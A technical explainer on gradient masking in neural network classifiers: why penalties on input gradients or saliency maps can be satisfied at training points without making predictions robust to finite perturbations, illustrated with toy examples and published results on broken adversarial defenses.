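# Gradient masking and manipulable saliency: how a network can satisfy a gradient regularizer without changing its behavior

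## Input gradients, saliency maps and the penalties placed on them

A gradient regularizer is a term in a neural network's training objective that depends on the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. One kind penalizes large slopes in any direction and is meant to keep small changes to an input from changing the prediction. Another penalizes the slope only along features that people have marked as irrelevant and is meant to stop the network from using them. Training evaluates these slopes only at the training examples, but both goals concern how the network responds when the input changes by a finite amount. Training can therefore bring the regularizer close to zero while the network still responds to such changes much as it did before.

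Two research communities separately discovered this gap between a network's input gradients and its behavior. Researchers who defend image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs call it gradient masking. Researchers who study explanations of network predictions encountered it when they found that they could manipulate saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of an input a prediction depends on. Both groups use the same few concepts, most of which can be defined using a classifier with two features.

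### Gradients and saliency maps

Take a classifier that sorts inputs into class A or class B on the basis of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its score for class A is

z = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂

and its score for class B is always zero. The softmax, a function that turns class scores into probabilities that sum to one, then gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the input (1, 2) the score is 1 and p is about 0.73.

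The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a network's output or loss with respect to each component of the input. One such output is the logit, a class's score before the softmax, and its input gradient is called the logit gradient. For a linear classifier with logit 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, the logit gradient is (2, −0.5), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Because the classifier is linear, these rates hold at every input and over any distance, so raising x₁ by 10 raises the logit by 20. In a deep network, the logit gradient varies from input to input, and at each input it describes only the response to an infinitesimal change.

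The loss gradient is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, where the loss is computed from the softmax output. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), and with A as the correct class, the loss gradient in the example equals −(1 − p) times the logit gradient. At (1, 2) that is about (−0.54, 0.13). At (3, 2), where the score is 5 and p is 0.993, it is about (−0.013, 0.003), which is forty times smaller, although the logit gradient is still (2, −0.5). The loss gradient can therefore be small either because the score depends weakly on the input or because the classifier is already confident in the correct class. For more than two classes, the loss gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇ₓzₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

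A saliency map assigns each input feature a score for how much the prediction depends on it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network's class score is approximately linear near a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the components of the logit gradient. The saliency map is the absolute value of each component, with the largest value taken across color channels where a pixel has several. For the two-feature classifier, the map is (2, 0.5). A single backward pass through the network computes it, which helps explain its popularity. Simonyan and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, a reason they gave for a companion technique in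 the same paper.

### The gradient-norm penalty

Training networks to have small input gradients is older than deep learning. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added to the training error a term that depends on the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. They wanted to improve accuracy on characters outside the training set. They called the procedure double backpropagation and published a longer journal paper on it in 1992.

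In *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, Flake and Pearlmutter described double backpropagation as a combination of two regularizers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training with noise. In a linear model, the gradient penalty and weight decay are the same. For the two-feature classifier, a squared penalty on the logit gradient is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, the sum of its squared weights, and shrinking those weights reduces the classifier's response to input changes of any size, at every input. With nonlinear layers, the size of the weights does not determine the size of the derivatives, which was the reason to penalize the derivatives directly.

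Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, took up the method as a defense against inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. For one training example x with label y, their objective is

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇ₓL is the loss gradient, the double bars denote Euclidean length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the standard gradient-norm penalty, but there are others. Some penalize logits or class probabilities instead of the loss. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalized the gradient of every output separately, partly because a penalty on the loss gradient has little effect once the network classifies an example well. The numbers at (3, 2) above are an instance: the penalty there is almost nil and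 the classifier's weights have not moved.

Training on any of these terms requires second derivatives. To lower an ordinary loss, the optimizer needs to know how the loss changes with each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so the optimizer needs to know how that derivative changes with each weight:

∇_θ‖∇ₓL‖² = 2 (∂²L/∂θ∂x) ∇ₓL

where θ stands for the weights. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, explains the computation by treating the forward pass, which produces the loss, and the backward pass, which produces the input gradient, as one network of twice the depth. Backpropagation through this longer network gives the derivatives that training needs, and no one has to write out the full matrix of second derivatives. For a network of n layers, Etmann counts 4n − 1 of the expensive layer operations per step, against 2n − 1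 without the penalty, so the cost roughly doubles.

The method also works with the ReLU, the common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, even though the ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the slope of each piece depends on the weights, so training can change it.

These second derivatives are mixed, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. Curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves, depends on second derivatives with respect to the input alone. The gradient-norm penalty does not include curvature.

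### The saliency penalty

A network can predict well for a bad reason. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients did do better in the hospital records, because they had received more intensive care. Held-out data from the same source would not expose this error, because it contains the same misleading pattern.

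Their remedy was to let people say which features a prediction should not depend on and to penalize the saliency of those features. The general form, as Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, write it for methods of this family, is, for one example and leaving aside an ordinary penalty on the weights,

L(x, y) + λ‖m ⊙ s(x)‖²

Here s(x) is the saliency map, m is a mask that is 1 at each feature people have marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is componentwise multiplication. In a set of chest X-rays, the mask might cover the tag that identifies the hospital. If someone marks x₂ as irrelevant in the two-feature classifier, and s is the logit gradient, the penalty is λ × 0.25. A large enough λ drives the weight on x₂ towards zero, so the classifier ignores x₂.

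For s, Ross and colleagues used the input gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes instead of the logit gradient, mainly because this worked best in practice. A mask of all zeros switches the penalty off, while a mask of all ones turns it into a gradient-norm penalty on this sum rather than on the loss. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, therefore treats the two penalties as one method, in which the gradient-norm penalty encourages simple explanations and the masked version encourages explanations that agree with expert knowledge.

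Ross and colleagues shrank the saliency of irrelevant features but left relevant ones alone, because a relevant feature may properly have a small gradient far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They also considered changing the irrelevant features directly and watching the prediction, but this would have required domain-specific rules for what counts as a sensible change, which the gradient does not need. Their stated premise was that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, constraining the explanations should also bring the behavior into line.

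### What the penalties are for

Ross and Doshi-Velez use the gradient-norm penalty as a defense. They want the divergence between predictions and labels to stay nearly the same when any input changes slightly, so L(x + δ, y) should be close to L(x, y) for every perturbation δ up to some size ε. The saliency penalty is meant to keep the prediction the same whatever values the marked features take. Both goals concern finite changes to the input, and in the saliency case those changes may be large. For example, replacing one hospital's tag with another's, or erasing it, can change the marked pixels by as much as their range allows.

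A gradient gives only a first-order approximation of how a finite change in the input affects the loss. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains that, to first order, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε raises the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of the loss gradient. If instead each feature may change by at most ε, the rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. At (1, 2) in the example, that sum is 0.67. For ε = 0.1 the formula predicts a rise of 0.067, and the true rise is 0.074. For ε = 0.5 it predicts 0.34, and the true rise is 0.51. The classifier's score is linear, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the softmax and the logarithm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for finite perturbations,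 but they judge from their experiments that the first-order term usually does.

### Adversarial examples, PGD and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images with changes people can hardly see, and they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. The 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* still uses much the same definition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear model has adversarial examples if it has enough features. If every feature moves by ε in the direction that favors the wrong answer, the score changes by ε times the sum of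 the absolute weights, and this sum grows with the number of features. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features, so with an average absolute weight of 0.01, a shift of only 0.001 per feature moves the score by 1.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the loss gradient once and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps, because in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

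xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL))

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set, for example all inputs that differ from the original by at most ε in each feature. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, PGD on the two-feature classifier goes from (1, 2) to (0.8, 2.2) and (0.6, 2.4). The third step reaches (0.4, 2.6), outside the allowed set, and the projection brings it back to (0.5, 2.5). The score there is −0.25, so the classifier now answers B. In practice attackers often restart the search from several random points in the allowed set. Every step relies on the gradient at the current point.

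Adversarial training uses such attacks to make the training data harder. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the loss on the original example and the loss on its altered copy. Mądry and colleagues put the whole aim into one formula,

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

in which S is the set of allowed perturbations and E denotes the average over the data. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the loss low even there. For very small ε this is close to a gradient-norm penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, training on the equal mixture amounts to adding ε/2 times the length of the loss gradient, without the square that double backpropagation usually carries. At larger ε the two methods part, because adversarial training evaluates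 the loss at a point some distance from the training example, while the penalty uses only the slope at the example itself.

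## Why a small gradient at the data points does not limit change over a distance

### The change is an integral of slopes

A gradient penalty acts on the slope at a training example, which is only the first slope the output follows as the input moves away. Let the input travel in a straight line from x to x + d. At each position the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes, and the total change is the integral of those rates:

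f(x + d) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + td) · d dt

Here t runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the perturbed one, and the dot product keeps only the part of the gradient that points along d. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) use this identity to calculate how far an input must move before the classifier's answer can change. The identity also holds for ReLU networks, although their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

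A penalty at x constrains the integrand only at t = 0. A single point contributes nothing to an integral, so training can reduce the integrand there to zero without changing the total, provided the slope is larger further along the segment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient saliency map gives the only feature no importance, yet moving that feature back to 0 changes the output by 1. To fix this, the paper proposes integrated gradients, which scores each feature by adding up gradients along the whole path to the input from a baseline such as a black image. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

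Ordinary image classifiers flatten in a similar way without any penalty. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the logit of the correct class as a blank baseline gradually turned into a photograph, for 2,500 ImageNet images. On average, the logit had made 90 percent of its total change after 28 percent of the path in Inception-v3, and after 38 and 49 percent in two other networks. Over the rest of the path the logit changed little, but the gradient's length stayed well above zero, so the networks were flat near the photograph along this one direction and still sloped in others. A gradient-norm penalty encourages flatness in all directions, but only at the photograph itself.

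### A staircase with zero slope at every data point

Suppose the training inputs are the integers and the correct output equals the input. The line f(x) = x fits these data perfectly, and so does

f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

because the sine is zero at every integer. The slope of this second function is 1 − cos(2πx), which is also zero at every integer. Its second derivative, 2π sin(2πx), is zero there too. A squared gradient penalty therefore charges the line 1 per example and the second function nothing, and adding a penalty on curvature at the data points would not change the ranking. The graph is a smooth staircase that climbs alongside the line, flat at the integers and steep between them.

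| Distance moved from a data point | Change in the line | Change in the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a step of 0.1, the staircase moves about a fifteenth as far as the line, so someone who tested only steps of this size would conclude that the penalty had worked. For steps of 0.5 and 1, the staircase moves as far as the line, because its slope rises between data points and reaches 2 at the midpoint, twice the slope of the line. If a classifier rounds the output to the nearest integer, the line and the staircase give the same answer for every input, because both cross each rounding threshold at the same place, so the staircase's decisions are no more robust than the line's at any distance.

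*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a sharper staircase, which rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. Its graph stays close to the line f(x) = x, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Adding it to a network reduces precision to 8 bits but otherwise leaves the network's operation intact. Goodfellow also gives a continuous version in which short ramps replace the jumps. When each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, the slope is zero at four out of five randomly chosen points, and narrower ramps bring that share as close to one as desired.

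### Steepness that the data require can only move

A function that is nearly flat at the data points can still change between them, but it must be steeper somewhere along the way. If the outputs at two inputs differ by D and the inputs are a distance L apart, the average slope along the segment between them is D/L. By the mean value theorem, a differentiable function has exactly this slope at some point on the segment. In a ReLU network the slope may jump past D/L without equaling it, but it must be at least D/L somewhere, because otherwise the average would be lower.

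For the integers, D and L are both 1, so every function that fits the data has a slope of at least 1 somewhere between each pair of neighbors. If the slope is zero at the data points, it must exceed 1 in between to make up for the flat parts. Similarly, suppose two training images of different classes lie 20 apart in Euclidean distance, and a network that fits their labels has a difference between the two class scores of +5 at one image and −5 at the other. Somewhere between the images, that difference must change by at least 0.5 per unit of distance. A gradient penalty at the two images can change where this happens but cannot prevent it unless the network fits the labels less closely.

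If the labels do not require a network's output to differ between two inputs, the output need not be steep anywhere between them. For example, if the rest of an X-ray is enough for a diagnosis, a network can ignore the hospital tag and have zero slope along the tag's pixels everywhere. But a saliency penalty at the training images is also zero for a network whose output is flat at each tag in the training set and steep between them, so the penalty does not favor the network that ignores the tag.

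Steep regions away from the data points are not always a problem. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Like the staircase, it has small gradients at the data and large ones elsewhere. Whether a steep region does harm depends on how far it lies from the data and whether the correct answer also changes there.

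### Curvature has to be small along the whole segment

A slope that is zero at the data point needs some distance to grow, and curvature limits how fast it can. If the curvature is at most K everywhere on the segment, the gradient can change by at most Ks over a distance s. Integrating this gives

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖d‖ + ½K‖d‖²

A gradient penalty reduces the first term. For a step of 0.5 from an integer on the staircase, that term is zero and K is 2π, so the bound is 0.79, while the true change is 0.5. The staircase's curvature at the integer is zero, so using that value in place of K would predict no change.

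The curvature at a point is even less informative in ReLU networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) note that the second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero, because the network bends only where its linear pieces meet. They therefore take the difference between the gradients at two points a distance h apart and divide it by h. The result depends on h. Starting from an integer on the staircase, h = 0.5 gives a curvature of 4, but h = 1 gives zero because the gradient is also zero at the second point.

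Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that causes an error, assuming the loss is quadratic around the input. As the gradient shrinks to zero, both bounds approach √(2c/ν), where c is the amount by which the loss must rise before the classifier errs and ν is the largest curvature. With c = 0.5 and ν = 100, that distance is 0.1. With the same c, a loss with no curvature and a gradient of length 1 would put the nearest error five times farther away, at 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

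Penalizing curvature at the data points as well does not guarantee a limit on change over a distance. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that depends on the gradient at x and on the largest curvature anywhere within a radius R of x. Finding that maximum takes too much computation during training, so they penalize the curvature at x instead, assuming the network is roughly quadratic nearby. Their networks withstood attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, better than networks trained with a gradient penalty alone. The substitute is evidently useful, but the theorem does not cover it. The staircase, for example, has zero curvature at every data point, so it would incur no curvature penalty.

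The change in loss can also be bounded without second derivatives. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) show that a perturbation d of size at most ε changes the loss by at most |d · ∇L(x)| + γ, where γ is the largest error of the linear approximation over all such perturbations. When the gradient is zero, γ alone bounds the change. They measured γ in networks they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the full range. It was around 10 in networks trained with only one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. A cross-entropy loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the correct class, so the term that a gradient penalty leaves out can be very large in a real network.

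### From the training points to everywhere else

Concluding that the gradient is small everywhere because it is small at the training points requires several inferences, and a gradient penalty alone does not justify any of them.

One can estimate the average gradient on new data from the same source by computing the penalty on held-out examples, just as one checks accuracy. This estimate does not cover data from another source, such as a hospital with different equipment.

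Held-out examples, however many there are, give no evidence that a small gradient at a data point means little change across its neighborhood. If all data fall on the integers, the staircase has a penalty of zero on every test set. That conclusion requires a bound on curvature, or on the error of the linear approximation, throughout the neighborhood. Without such a bound, it requires some reason to expect a smooth function. Strong smoothing provides that reason in a theorem that Heo and colleagues prove for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions.

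Sometimes the architecture and training procedure make a network smooth enough in practice. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer image classifier on ImageNet with a gradient-norm penalty, using only unaltered images. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes gradient-free ones, and let each pixel value change by up to 4/255. The classifier was right on 51.58 percent of the images, compared with 56.12 percent after adversarial training and none after ordinary training. The penalty did not rule out a staircase, but training did not produce one that mattered at this distance.

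Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success to smooth activation functions. In a smaller network, the same penalty gave 30.00 percent accuracy under attack with the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and 6.82 percent with the ReLU. The ReLU result is weak evidence for a staircase because that network's accuracy was only 16.94 percent even on unaltered images, so training had largely failed at the task.

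A small gradient near the data points does not by itself limit the effect of a large change to the input, because the path from the original input to the changed one need not stay near the data. For example, neighborhoods of radius 0.1 around the integers cover only a fifth of the number line. When one hospital's tag replaces another's, most of the images on the path between the two versions lie far from any training image. A gradient bound has to hold along the entire path to limit the change in output. It is often simpler to swap the tags and compare the two outputs.

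### An average gradient is not a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere, because the integral identity implies that if no slope on a path exceeds K, the total change cannot exceed K times the path's length. A gradient-norm penalty, by contrast, averages over chosen points. If 999 examples have gradients of length 0.01 and one has a gradient of length 10, the average length is about 0.02, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 10.

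Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee divides the gap between two class scores by the largest gradient of that gap within a ball around the input. Their regularizer, which they call a proxy, instead averages squared gradients only at the training points. A single bound on the gradient for the whole input space would be a poor replacement for the local maximum, because sharp transitions between classes inflate it. In their networks with one hidden layer, local bounds gave guarantees up to eight times larger than the global bound did.

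Research on generative adversarial networks faced the same issue, because its theory calls for a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1. (A critic is a network that scores samples so that another network can learn to produce better ones.) *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) treats enforcing this constraint everywhere as intractable and penalizes the gradient at random points on lines between real and generated samples. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) makes explicit that the sampling distribution then determines where the constraint applies. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) objects that such penalties do not directly target the maximum gradient. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) responds to this problem by penalizing only the largest gradient in each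 training batch. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) instead searches for pairs of inputs that violate the constraint badly, on the hypothesis that random pairs fall far short of the worst violation.

Penalties at sampled points remain common. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, define the Lipschitz constant over all pairs of inputs, then penalize the gradient at the states a robot controller visits during training. They reasonably call this local regularization, but even a local Lipschitz constant applies to a neighborhood around each state, not just the state itself.

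Sampling along the lines between data points removes the staircase's advantage. The average squared slope over a segment is at least (D/L)², and only a constant slope attains that minimum. Over the interval from 0 to 1, the average is 1 for the line and 1.5 for the staircase, so the line now has the lower penalty. Narrower ramps raise the average further, but a random sample is less likely to land on one. Goodfellow uses a staircase to show this problem in CLEVER, a score that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points. If every sampled gradient is zero, the estimate is zero, as it would be for a constant network. The largest sampled gradient is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a guarantee of robustness needs an upper bound.

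### What counts as superficial satisfaction

Superficial satisfaction is the case in which a gradient regularizer's value is low while the network's response to finite perturbations is about what it was without the regularizer. To make this exact, train one network with the regularizer and another in the same way without it. On held-out data, measure two quantities for each:

- G, the average length of the gradient that the regularizer penalizes (for a saliency penalty, only its components along the marked features);
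- S(ε), the share of inputs whose predicted class some allowed perturbation of size at most ε can change.

The regularized network satisfies the penalty superficially at size ε if its G is a small fraction of the other network's while its S(ε) is nearly the same. The thresholds are conventions, such as requiring G to be below a tenth of the other network's value and S(ε) to be above nine tenths. Differences in S(ε) also need to be compared with the variation between training runs. If the network outputs a number instead of a class, the average of the largest change within ε can replace S(ε). By that measure, the staircase satisfies the penalty superficially compared with the line at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, but not at ε = 0.1.

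For classifiers, counting changed decisions has an advantage over measuring changes in the logits, because halving every logit also halves the logit gradient and every change in the logits but alters no prediction. Finlay and Oberman (2019) similarly note in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that smaller loss gradients do not help if the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the classifier errs shrinks along with them. A large gradient does not imply a large S(ε) either, since small ripples can make gradients large while hardly changing a network's values.

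A reduction may be real but small. If a weak penalty lowers the gradient's length by a fifth and the response to perturbations falls by about as much, the penalty has worked as intended and simply needs more weight. In superficial satisfaction the gradient falls a long way and the response does not follow. (The comparison should use the length and not its square, because a squared penalty already falls by 36 percent when the length falls by 20.)

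A penalty can also fail to generalize. If the staircase is stretched so that its slope is 1 − cos(πx), with the even integers as training data and the odd integers as test data, every test prediction is correct but the slope at the test points is 2. This is ordinary overfitting of the penalty. Computing G on held-out data reveals it, and more training examples would reduce it. The original staircase has zero slope at every integer, so for data on the integers, neither held-out data nor more training examples would help.

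A harder case for the definition is a classifier that is truly flat around each image out to 8/255, the largest perturbation tested, and has a decision boundary at 9/255. Its gradients are small and no tested perturbation changes its answer. Whether the penalty helped depends on where the boundaries lie in the network trained without it. If they lie at 3/255, the penalty has tripled the distance to an error, and the improvement at 8/255 is real. At 10/255 both networks fail on every image, so the effect is "superficial" at that size under the definition, despite the gain at smaller ones. If the unpenalized network's boundaries are also at 9/255, the penalty has not increased the distance to an error. A test at 8/255 would not show this, because neither network would make an error.

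A single radius is therefore not enough. It is reasonable to call a network's satisfaction of a penalty superficial without qualification only if the penalty leaves S(ε) nearly unchanged over the whole range of perturbation sizes it was meant to protect against. By that standard, the label does not apply to the flat classifier if the range ends at 8/255 and the unpenalized network failed within it. One may still object that the range was too short, since people would see no difference between an image and a copy perturbed by 9/255.

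Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet results show how much the choice of radius can matter. They counted an error when the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, a gradient penalty lowered the error rate under attack from 90.21 to 52.79 percent. At 8/255 it lowered the rate only from 98.94 to 95.93 percent. The penalty had moved the boundaries considerably farther out, though for most images not beyond 8/255, and the average Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial image they found had risen from 0.55 to 1.75. A test at 8/255 alone would have made this improvement look superficial. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their Swin Transformer with pixel changes from zero to 32/255. Its accuracy under PGD declined smoothly and stayed within ten percentage points of the adversarially trained network's throughout, so the penalty had not just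 moved the boundaries to slightly beyond 4/255.

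## What gradient masking is and where it was found

### The attack that gave the condition its name

Trained classifiers can have the same defect as the constructed staircase function. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) came across it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* while studying an attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the labels it returns. The attacker uses those labels to train a second network, the substitute, then computes adversarial examples from the substitute's gradients and submits them to the original classifier. A classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online misclassified 84.24 percent of these examples.

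Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its output is constant except where the closest example changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still succeed without using those gradients, because adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original.

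They then tested two defenses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier network. The fast gradient sign method failed to fool the distilled network when they used that network's own gradients, but succeeded when they used the gradients of a substitute network. They thought this was probably because distillation shrinks the gradients only near the training points.

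The other defense was adversarial training with one-step attacks. A network trained on changes of 0.15 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was attacked with changes of 0.4. It misclassified 43.29 percent of the examples computed from its own gradients and 71.25 percent of those computed from a substitute's. When the training changes were 0.3 instead, it misclassified 29.56 and 10.30 percent, respectively, so attacks using its own gradients now worked better, as one would expect. Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model robust to infinitesimal perturbations is a form of gradient masking, and that defenses should target finite perturbations.

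### Three ways a defense can spoil its gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that necessarily follows from a defense's design, in contrast to masking that a network learns during training. They describe three types, and small examples show how each can leave adversarial examples in place.

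Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defense includes a non-differentiable operation or because of numerical error. Suppose the two-feature classifier, whose score for class A is 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, first rounds each feature to the nearest tenth. Tiny changes to the input (1, 2) no longer affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But the classifier outputs B at (0.5, 2.5), as it did without the rounding. Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses Athalye and colleagues examined, similarly discretizes images by turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000.

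An attacker can get around the rounding by applying it when computing predictions but replacing it with a smooth function when computing gradients. This function can be the identity, because rounding barely changes the input. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Stochastic gradients result from randomness in the defense. Suppose the classifier drops each feature half the time and doubles it otherwise. Depending on the draw, the logit gradient is (4, −1), (4, 0), (0, −1) or (0, 0), while the average is still (2, −0.5). An attacker who relies on a single draw may get a direction that ignores one feature, or no direction at all. The attacker can avoid this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

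Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the input. For example, a defense might clean each pixel by replacing its value x with 3x² − 2x³ six times, which pulls values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. Changing a pixel from 0.3 to 0.7 then changes its cleaned value from almost 0 to almost 1. Yet the derivative of the six steps together is about 0.000002 at 0.3, while at 0.5 it is about 11. Attackers can avoid differentiating through the chain by using BPDA, or by searching only among inputs that the cleaning step leaves unchanged.

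### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. They studied the nine whose authors argued that the defense withstood an attacker with full access to the network, leaving out two with mathematical guarantees and one designed only to stop attackers without that access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

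| Method | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
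| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

Each method's drop in accuracy from its original evaluation is more informative than the accuracies themselves, which can't be compared across methods because the datasets and perturbation sizes differ. PixelDefend, which replaces each image with a more probable one nearby, had kept 46 percent accuracy in its designers' tests. Random resizing had kept 32.8 percent, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over random draws made that attack feasible.

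Masking can also weaken a defense that works. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 percent. BPDA reduced this to 30 percent, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The encoding had spoiled the gradients used by the attack during training, so the network trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

Two of the seven cases are less clear. The intrinsic-dimensionality detector was not proposed as a defense, and Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence adversarial examples computed on the original classifier, without attacking the detector's gradients. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The actual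 defense searches imperfectly for the closest image and disrupts many of these examples, so their attack on it succeeded on only 45 percent of images.

The seven-of-nine rate therefore applies only to new defenses at one conference, and none of the seven was a gradient penalty. Weak evaluation continued after that conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defenses, even though the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own methods.

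### Conditions that resemble masking

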